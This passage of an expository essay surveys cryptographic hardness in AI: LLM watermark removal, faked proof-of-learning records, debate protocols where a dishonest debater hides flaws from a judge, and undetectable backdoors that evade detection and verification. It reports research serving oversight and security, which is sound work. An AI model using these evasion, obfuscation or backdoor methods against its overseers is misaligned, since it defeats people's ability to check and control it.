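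| The system reveals nothing else that helps an attacker | NTRUSign, whose signatures revealed the shape of the secret basis |
| The instances are hard at the size in use | The Ajtai-Dwork cipher in 32 dimensions |
| They will stay hard for the attackers expected over the system's life | Distorted-text CAPTCHAs, which neural networks learned to read |

The second premise implies worst-case hardness, but worst-case hardness has its own row because it is often the only premise a designer has evidence for, such as a proof of NP-completeness.

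Even if all six premises hold, the attacker fails only at the task that a proof connects to the hard problem. An attacker who can reach the same goal another way doesn't have to solve that problem.

### What a watermark theorem covers

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a program picks one at random. A watermark makes these choices depend on a secret key, so someone with the key can later recognise the text.

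Suppose the only tokens are 0 and 1, and the model gives 1 a probability of 70 percent. Normally, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is below 0.7. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) instead computes the number from the key and the earlier text. The number still looks random to anyone without the key. A detector with the key can recompute the numbers and find that 1s coincide with low numbers more often than they would by chance.

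Christ and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently tell the watermarked model from the original, even after many queries with prompts they choose. This property, called undetectability, requires only that one-way functions exist. They also prove that text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector, which matters to students accused of using AI. Both results hold for every language model and make no assumptions about the text.

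The detector works only if the model had enough choice about what to write. Christ and colleagues measure this by a response's empirical entropy, which is −log2 of its probability, so a response with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. If a prompt has only one possible answer, a watermark would have to change that answer, and users could notice. If a scheme marks responses that have only t bits of entropy, an outsider can detect the watermark with roughly 2^t queries, ignoring slower-growing factors, or about a million queries for 20 bits.

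The two premises about distributions hold unusually well for undetectability, because the designer generates the key and can describe exactly how. Nobody can describe the text's distribution as precisely, but that affects only how often the detector succeeds.

### Hiding a watermark and keeping it there

A user who can't see a watermark can still destroy it by rewording or translating the text, without finding the key or solving the hard problem. The 2023 scheme tolerates cropping, but its detector needs a long enough unaltered passage.

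Christ and colleagues proved that any undetectable watermark can in principle be removed if users can dictate how a response begins. The attack in their proof needs a separate query for every token. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, it would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token response from $0.48 to about $960, so they considered it probably impractical.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks, which survive a stated set of changes, from strong ones, which no efficient attacker can remove without making the text noticeably worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if attackers can judge the quality of a response and make random changes that often preserve it. The attacker doesn't have to keep the meaning, because a different essay that would earn the same grade is just as useful. Zhang and colleagues expect both conditions to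 become easier to meet as AI improves, so resistance to removal will probably weaken over a system's life.

Weak watermarks still have uses. Zhang and colleagues mention keeping AI-generated text out of training data, making cheating on assignments less convenient, and tracing exact copies. Designers can also prove that a weak watermark survives certain kinds of edits, and since 2023 they have tried to extend these proofs to more kinds.

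### Pseudorandom codes

Most of this work uses pseudorandom codes, which *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced. The secret key is a list of checks, each of which requires a few specific positions in a string of 0s and 1s to contain an even number of 1s. The encoder produces a string that passes every check, flips some of its digits at random, and gives it to the model in place of ordinary random numbers. The detector recovers an approximate copy of the string from the text and counts how many checks the copy passes.

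Suppose each check covers three positions and, after editing, 10 percent of the digits are wrong. A check still passes if none or two of its digits are wrong, which has a probability of

0.9³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.756.

Out of 1,000 checks, about 756 should pass on watermarked text and 500 on other text. Checks that cover more positions are harder for an attacker to discover, but they tolerate fewer errors. With ten positions per check, the pass rate for watermarked text falls to about 55 percent.

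Christ and Gunn prove that the strings look random if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that no attacker can solve learning parity with noise, the version of learning with errors that uses only 0s and 1s, in about 2^√n steps. The second is that no polynomial-time attacker can solve either that problem or the problem of spotting the planted checks. The resulting watermark survives cropping, random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, and random deletions at any fixed rate below one.

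People who want to remove a watermark choose their edits deliberately. Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra (2024) proved that one watermarking code resists a constant fraction of insertions, substitutions and deletions chosen by an attacker. But Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) point out in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that this code requires many high-entropy tokens. Their own scheme needs only one bit of entropy in a fixed share of the tokens, and it resists random substitutions. To cover random deletions as well, they assume "natural" prompts, for which errors in the code behave like independent coin flips. They concede that this assumption is "rather unrealistic", because in most real language neighbouring tokens depend on each other and many have low entropy.

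A guarantee must also specify what the attacker wants and what access they have. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) treats forgery separately from removal. A forger tries to produce text that passes as watermarked even though the model wrote nothing close to it. According to *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), if attackers can query the detector, the underlying code must withstand attackers who can query its decoder. Some newer proposals specify the attacker in their titles, such as *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026).

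### Weak watermark keys

The proofs for pseudorandom codes are asymptotic. Wang, Wang and colleagues published the first analysis at realistic sizes in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (December 2025). They studied Christ and Gunn's code, which they considered the only practical one, in a version that uses a public key to embed watermarks and a secret key to detect them.

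Wang and colleagues found that the key generator often produced weak keys. It makes most rows of the public key by adding a few rows from a small pool. At the largest size they studied, with three positions in each check, the generator makes about 130,000 random picks from only about 860,000 possible sums, so thousands of pairs of rows are identical. Routers with few starting states generated the same primes for the same reason. The repeated rows let an outsider detect the watermark. With three or four positions in each check, nearly every key was weak. They proposed a revised generator that makes weak keys much rarer.

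A better generator does not fix the problem of size. Wang and colleagues estimated that an image watermark based on these codes offered less than 46 bits of security against detection. For text, resistance to their removal attack could not exceed 75 bits with strings of up to 131,072 digits. Reaching 128 bits would take more than 16 million digits, while the longest model outputs at the time had about 33,000 tokens. When they tried the text scheme on the language model DeepSeek, the tokens had too little entropy for even the legitimate detector to find the watermark at reasonable text quality. They thought image watermarks might still be practical, though easier to detect than the theory suggests.

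*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) bases its codes on a different assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. This conjecture follows from an earlier one, but both are relatively new. The paper invites cryptanalysis of the general form, which few people have had time to attempt so far.

### Proof-of-learning

A company may need to prove that it trained a model itself, or to check that a contractor did the training it paid for. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed using a training record as evidence. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of data. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used. A verifier then reruns some of the intervals and compares the results with the saved weights.

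Rerunning training steps rarely gives exactly the same results, because hardware and software introduce small random errors. In one test, Jia and colleagues measured these errors as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained image classifiers. The error was 0.001 after rerunning a single step and 0.955 after rerunning all 78,000. The verifier therefore compares short intervals and accepts any difference below a threshold. To save computation, it checks only the largest updates.

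Jia and colleagues argued that a thief with the final weights would need at least as much computation to fake a training record as to train the model. They assumed the thief also had the training data and settings, but not the random choices made in training. The number of possible paths through training grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the thief could not expect to recover the original path. Each step backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as a training step. They compared the scheme to Bitcoin's proof-of-work, in which a puzzle takes a lot of computation to solve but very little to check.

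However, a suitable path can be easy to find even when there are many paths, just as a superincreasing knapsack is easy to solve even when there are many possible selections. The thief also needs only a record that the verifier accepts, not the original path. The calculation about working backwards does not cover other ways to make such a record.

All seven members of the original team later helped show that faking a record can take less computation than training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) exploited the verifier's tolerance for errors and its practice of checking only some steps, so they did not need a faster way to reverse training. Another group had already reported a way to fake records with less computation, but Fang and colleagues found that a verifier could stop it by comparing shorter intervals.

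Fang and colleagues identified three unproved assumptions behind the original claim:

- A verifier can reproduce honest steps to within a small, known error.
- Checking a subset of the steps is as good as checking all of them.
- Nobody who has the final weights can construct a valid record more cheaply than by training.

Their practical attacks exploited the first two. They had no practical attack on the third, but proving it would require solving open problems in learning theory, such as whether only one path leads to a given set of weights. As partial repairs, they suggested making trainers commit to their data in advance and using a threshold that accounts for each update's direction. The new threshold stopped every known attack in their tests, but they could not prove it was the best possible.

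*PoTS* (2025) moves the checks into the training run so that an auditor can catch tampering early, and describes its method as a "lightweight, heuristic alternative" to repeating the whole computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) relies more on standard cryptography. Its software records a short fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, chains each record to the earlier ones, and replays a random sample of the updates. If it replays 1 percent of them, a single false update has a 99 percent chance of escaping replay, while 500 have a 0.7 percent chance of all escaping. The fingerprints are meant to catch weights that someone swaps between recorded updates.

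With a model of about 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. Liu and Sharma say that fully cryptographic proofs of training are usually too slow, and cite one that takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge digital signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. Their faster version also assumes that the trainer cannot copy or alter a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer. They call this an engineering assumption. It depends on how well the program hides its secrets, and no theorem connects that to a stated mathematical problem. The system certifies which data went into a model, whereas proof-of-learning certifies how much work a fake would take. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*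 (2026) suggests another way to prove who trained a model, using a secret that the trainer plants in it.

### Classifiers protected by signatures

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Research on provable robustness had focused on showing that no such change exists within a given distance of an image. Garg, Jha and colleagues asked in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) whether a classifier could be robust even if such changes exist, as long as attackers cannot find them in a reasonable time.

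Researchers have constructed a classification task in which limits on an attacker's computing power are enough to protect the classifier. They start with any classifier that small changes can fool, and attach to each input a short digital signature and the public key for checking it. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid, so an attacker who alters an input must forge a signature. This is infeasible for efficient attackers if suitable one-way functions exist, but an attacker with unlimited computing power could do it by exhaustive search. Suppose the original classifier mislabels 2 percent of ordinary inputs, and an unlimited attacker can raise that to 90 percent. On the new task, an unlimited attacker can still cause an error rate of about 90 percent, but an efficient one can cause only about 2 percent.

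Each input has its own key, so an attacker might replace the key and sign the altered input with the new one. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it changes too many digits to count as a small change to the original input. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can submit an entirely new input, because anyone can create a key and sign with it.

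Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If efficient and unlimited attackers have different success rates against a classifier, and its inputs are easy to sample, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. In Impagliazzo's terms, this kind of robustness is impossible in Algorithmica and Heuristica.

The best argument for the approach is that it gave the first proof that an attacker's limited computing power can help a classifier. The number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, so searching for a harmful change might be infeasible for natural tasks too. Garg and colleagues left that question open for practical problems such as image classification, and it still appears to be open. The signatures provide all the extra protection in their construction, so the original classifier does not get better at recognising altered pictures. A car that has to recognise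 a traffic sign cannot rely on someone having signed the image beforehand.

### Natural data has no key generator

A cryptographer can write down the procedure that generates a scheme's keys, so a proof can refer to it, as Regev's does, but nobody can do this for the photographs a car's camera will take or the essays users will request. Garg and colleagues say the precise nature of such distributions is "yet to be understood".

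Without a stated distribution, average-case hardness has no exact meaning, and nobody can check whether a deployed system satisfies it. Researchers can test attacks on sample inputs, but users and attackers will choose the inputs after deployment. A watermark that works on essays may fail on code, where the next token is often nearly determined by the preceding text.

Nobody has built a trapdoor into natural data, which might make it seem safer than cryptographic keys in one respect. But it is full of regularities, which are what allow a neural network to learn from it. An attacker can train on similar data and look for regularities that help with an attack.

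Designers can reduce the problem by relying on the hardness of something they generate themselves, such as a watermark key, a signature or a chain of hashes. These can also be weak, but they are easier to analyse and repair. Wang and colleagues found weak keys, but because the key generator was fully specified, they could calculate how often it produced them and design a better one. Fang and colleagues could not calculate the best error threshold for proof-of-learning this way, because nobody has a precise model of the noise in training.

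## Claims that hardness puts a task beyond AI or its overseers

Some people argue from intractability that AI cannot far surpass people, or that people cannot check what an AI system will do. Proving that a problem has some hard instances does not establish either conclusion, just as it does not establish that a cipher is secure. Both conclusions depend on whether the instances that AI systems or their overseers will face are hard.

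### Satisfiability in practice

Satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT with no limit on the number of variables in each condition, was the first problem proved NP-complete. Yet engineers routinely run satisfiability solvers in computer security and theorem proving, as Gwern notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, and some planning problems translate into formulas with millions of variables and conditions. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is also NP-hard. People have found the shortest route for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a world tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length.

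Formulas from industry usually describe something people designed, such as a circuit, in which one decision forces many others. Solvers exploit this structure, much as attackers exploited regularities in keys, though nobody fully understands why solvers do so well.

Random formulas lack these regularities. Suppose each condition involves three variables picked at random. A solver soon finds a solution if there are few conditions per variable, because solutions are plentiful, and soon runs into contradictions if there are many. The hardest formulas have about 4.26 conditions per variable, the ratio at which large random formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. Near that ratio, solvers that handle industrial formulas with millions of variables have struggled to prove that a formula with only a thousand variables has no solution.

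### Complexity and superintelligence

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that AI cannot rapidly design ever more intelligent successors, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. In one post, Naam assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a system of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of designing a system grows as the square of that system's intelligence, the second system can build one of intelligence 2.8, which can build one of 3.4, and no later system exceeds 4.

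Gwern objects that this holds computing resources fixed. In the example, ten times as much computing power would raise the ceiling from 4 to 40. Even with a ceiling of 4, AI would have four times the research ability of the team that built the first system.

Gwern also reconstructs the broader argument. In this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult, and agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. The best agent therefore handles only slightly larger cases than its rivals, so its rewards are only slightly greater and the long-term consequences are small. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every premise questionable or false.

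The claim about NP-hard tasks is the weakest. NP-hardness concerns exact answers to the worst cases, and an agent can often accept an approximate answer, specialise in the cases it meets or change the task, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows markings on the floor. Naam's first example of a hard problem was protein folding, but AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, later predicted the shapes of many natural proteins accurately. Natural proteins are not arbitrary instances of the problem, because living things depend on proteins that fold reliably.

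The size of the best agent's lead depends on the problem. If solving it takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables, which supports the argument that the lead is slight. If it takes n^2 steps, the same computer can handle instances about 32 times as large. Gwern adds that small advantages can compound and that people can run many copies of an AI system. Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that robots would only need better rules of thumb than people have to defeat humanity, and could do so without solving arbitrary NP problems.

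These replies show only that complexity theory does not rule out superintelligence, not that it is coming. Hardness limits AI when someone else has chosen a hard instance, such as a well-generated encryption key. But an AI system might steal the key instead of computing it, and Gwern considers the difficulty of factoring among the least important influences on a system's security.

### Learning to behave like a person

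In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They imagined an engineer who can sample examples of situations and of how people behave in them. The engineer has to find a program of limited length whose success rate is at least

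|B_s| / |B| + ε(n),

where |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, and ε(n) is a small margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better.

The proof is a reduction from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Each instance is a source of inputs with yes-or-no labels, with the promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Someone with a learning method that worked on every source could tell which case holds by running it and checking whether the result beats chance. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no efficient method can learn from every source.

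Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that human behaviour is one particular source of data. The proof assumes only that a fast program can generate the data, so the data could include labels computed by a cryptographic hash function. A method that cannot learn those labels might still learn how people behave.

The same proof would apply to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify years ago. It would even imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable. Guerzhoy compares the error to calling a formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. If every condition involves at most two variables, the formula is easy, because each choice forces others and a solver can follow the chain.

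A defender could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, so records of their behaviour must contain parts that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy doubts this. People have little working memory, so they would write down the intermediate steps, and these make learning easier if the data includes them. If the data leaves out something essential, such as the secret key behind an encrypted message, the task is impossible but not an interesting test of intelligence.

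Van Rooij and colleagues also argued that the real task is at least as hard as their idealised version. This does not follow, because although the idealisation makes parts of the engineer's task easier, it also lets the data come from any source, which may make the task harder. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like cognition is learnable. A proof either way would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to account for methods that suit particular data, as convolutional networks suit images.

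Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make an impossibility claim that doesn't rely on complexity theory. They argue that human intelligence arises from complex systems that no model people can build will capture. The replies above do not address that argument. Landgrebe and Smith also discount rising benchmark scores, partly because training data may contain the test questions. Leaked test questions can't explain new results such as the AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though a mathematical proof does not test their claim about open-ended environments.

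### Verifying neural networks

Formal verification of a neural network proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, whereas a test checks only one input. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that verifying such networks is NP-complete, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

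A ReLU unit can represent one condition of a formula. For the condition "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit computes

max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which breaks the condition, and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit per condition, plus others that force each input to be 0 or 1, can reach a certain output only if the formula has a solution. Anyone who could verify every network could therefore tell whether any given formula has a solution.

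In practice, verifiers calculate bounds on what a network can output. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, each between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds those two results. If the verifier treats the sum and difference as independent, it gets a range from −4 to 4. If it tracks how both depend on the inputs, it gets a total of 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks a unit and computes tighter bounds separately for the cases where it is on and off. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every unit.

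Researchers measure progress in neural network verification through an annual competition, which had 16 main benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-best tool settled 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. One benchmark came from ACAS Xu, a set of small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on each property, and some runs never finished, whereas the 2026 limit was 116 seconds.

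| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 |

The 94 percent is a success rate on selected benchmarks, not on neural networks in general. A benchmark entered the main track only if at least half the participants voted for it. A deliberately simple tool settled 46 percent of the instances. Some VGGNet-16 instances allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, had fewer layers than usual so that verifiers could handle them. Another benchmark concerns chatbot safety, but the network being verified is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The language model that turns sentences into the classifier's inputs is not verified.

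Large language models are far too large for these methods. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the practical limit at roughly 10 million parameters, above which verifiers run out of time or produce bounds too loose to be useful. Memory is another obstacle, since standard tools need to fit the network's weights and their own working tables on one graphics processor. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports verifying a transformer with 265,000 parameters in about 54 seconds per sample. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a mechanism for closing quotation marks at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. However, the researchers had constructed that mechanism themselves, and it was not the one the original model used.

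Text models also have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts. A verifier that can only query the model must in the worst case try every one, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. Practical verification therefore needs a structured set of inputs, such as all strings that follow a given grammar. The worst-case bound does not apply to a tool that reads the weights.

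These limits come from network size, loose bounds and the lack of a precise statement of what a language model should do, and research may reduce all three. NP-completeness does not explain the limits, because verifying ACAS Xu networks is an instance of the same NP-complete problem.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise systems whose work is too complex for people to check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, breaking it into smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one of them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate lets a judge with limited time settle very hard questions, but they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

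When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people (*Debate update*, 2020), they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but neither could find the error in. They call this an obfuscated argument. For example, a fast test can prove that the 2,048-bit challenge number RSA-2048 is not prime, but a dishonest debater could still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. An honest opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot reliably tell which without being able to factor the number.

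Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably see through this example. They were more concerned about physics, where they built obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random finds the error only 1 percent of the time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed different rules. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and earns a reward for correctly saying whether its probability is too high or too low. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 99 percent chance of being true,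 and the prover cannot gain much because it doesn't know which one to pick.

The estimator could misuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every step of a correct argument. To prevent this, the method requires stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If a claim depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it, overturning the majority means changing a sixth of all the studies. That is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because a single error can ruin it.

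Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also proved that an estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover's reward low even if the argument is unstable. Without stability, the method may reject true claims but does not become unsafe. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which they corrected.

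The theorem's bound on the estimator's size grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of about a billion when q is 10. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct one, because every step needs the correct answers. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

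*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that removes some of these limits. The second debater can either win by showing that a decomposition is too sensitive or choose a subclaim to pursue. In the example of the studies, if the claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies said to support it do not, so a random choice finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. With five levels, 99 subclaims at each level and a ρ of 4, the protocol needs on the order of 4^5, or 1,024, debates, while checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments. The guarantee covers each question rather than an average, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does.

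Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only the answers people give and no information about how they reach them. They concluded that further progress depends on dropping that assumption.

Neither protocol has had a convincing practical test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators on reading comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, its prover barely changed during training, and even a larger prover produced subclaims with little connection to the original claim. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, but they acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation. Their results show how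 hard the protocol is to train but leave open whether it prevents obfuscated arguments.

Results for ordinary debate are more encouraging. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped AI judges more than advice from a single AI system did, if the judge was capable enough.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that lets an attacker control its output with a small, secret change to the input. Whoever plants the backdoor chooses the instance that a defender has to examine, just as a key generator chooses the instance that a codebreaker has to solve.

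In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. An observer who can only query the original and altered models cannot efficiently find any input on which they differ. For certain simple models that learn from randomly generated features, they proved that even an observer with the full weights and training data cannot efficiently tell whether a model contains a backdoor. The trainer uses the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. One version of this theorem assumes that a continuous form of learning with errors is hard.

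These theorems have a better foundation than the arguments about superintelligence and cognition, because they concern instances that the attacker generates from a stated distribution. The six premises behind a security measure still matter, but here the attacker needs them to be true. The theorems rule out a test that catches every backdoor, but they leave open a test that catches careless attackers. The result about visible weights does not cover ordinary language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through tampered training data are a different case.

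A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser and three colleagues showed this in 2025 for tasks whose correct answers follow a simple enough rule. If the rule is linear, for example, a user who wants the answer for x can pick a random r, query the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives x, so a secret alteration in x is unlikely to trigger the backdoor. Adding a random exponent can disguise a discrete logarithm in much the same way.

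Network verification has the same asymmetry. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but is harder to verify. Another benchmark in their competition contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard for standard searches to find. A high success rate on networks from cooperative developers is therefore weak evidence about a network from a developer who is hiding something. Even a correct proof may not be enough, because a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor when it converts the verified network into a running program.

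Overseers can use the same freedom if they control the training, but not if they receive a finished network from someone else. Developers can train a network to be easy to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. In one competition benchmark, two networks trained to withstand fairly large changes to small pictures correctly classified only about 57 percent of unaltered ones. A leading verifier still failed to settle 5 percent of 60,000 tests on that benchmark's networks within its 1,000-second limit.
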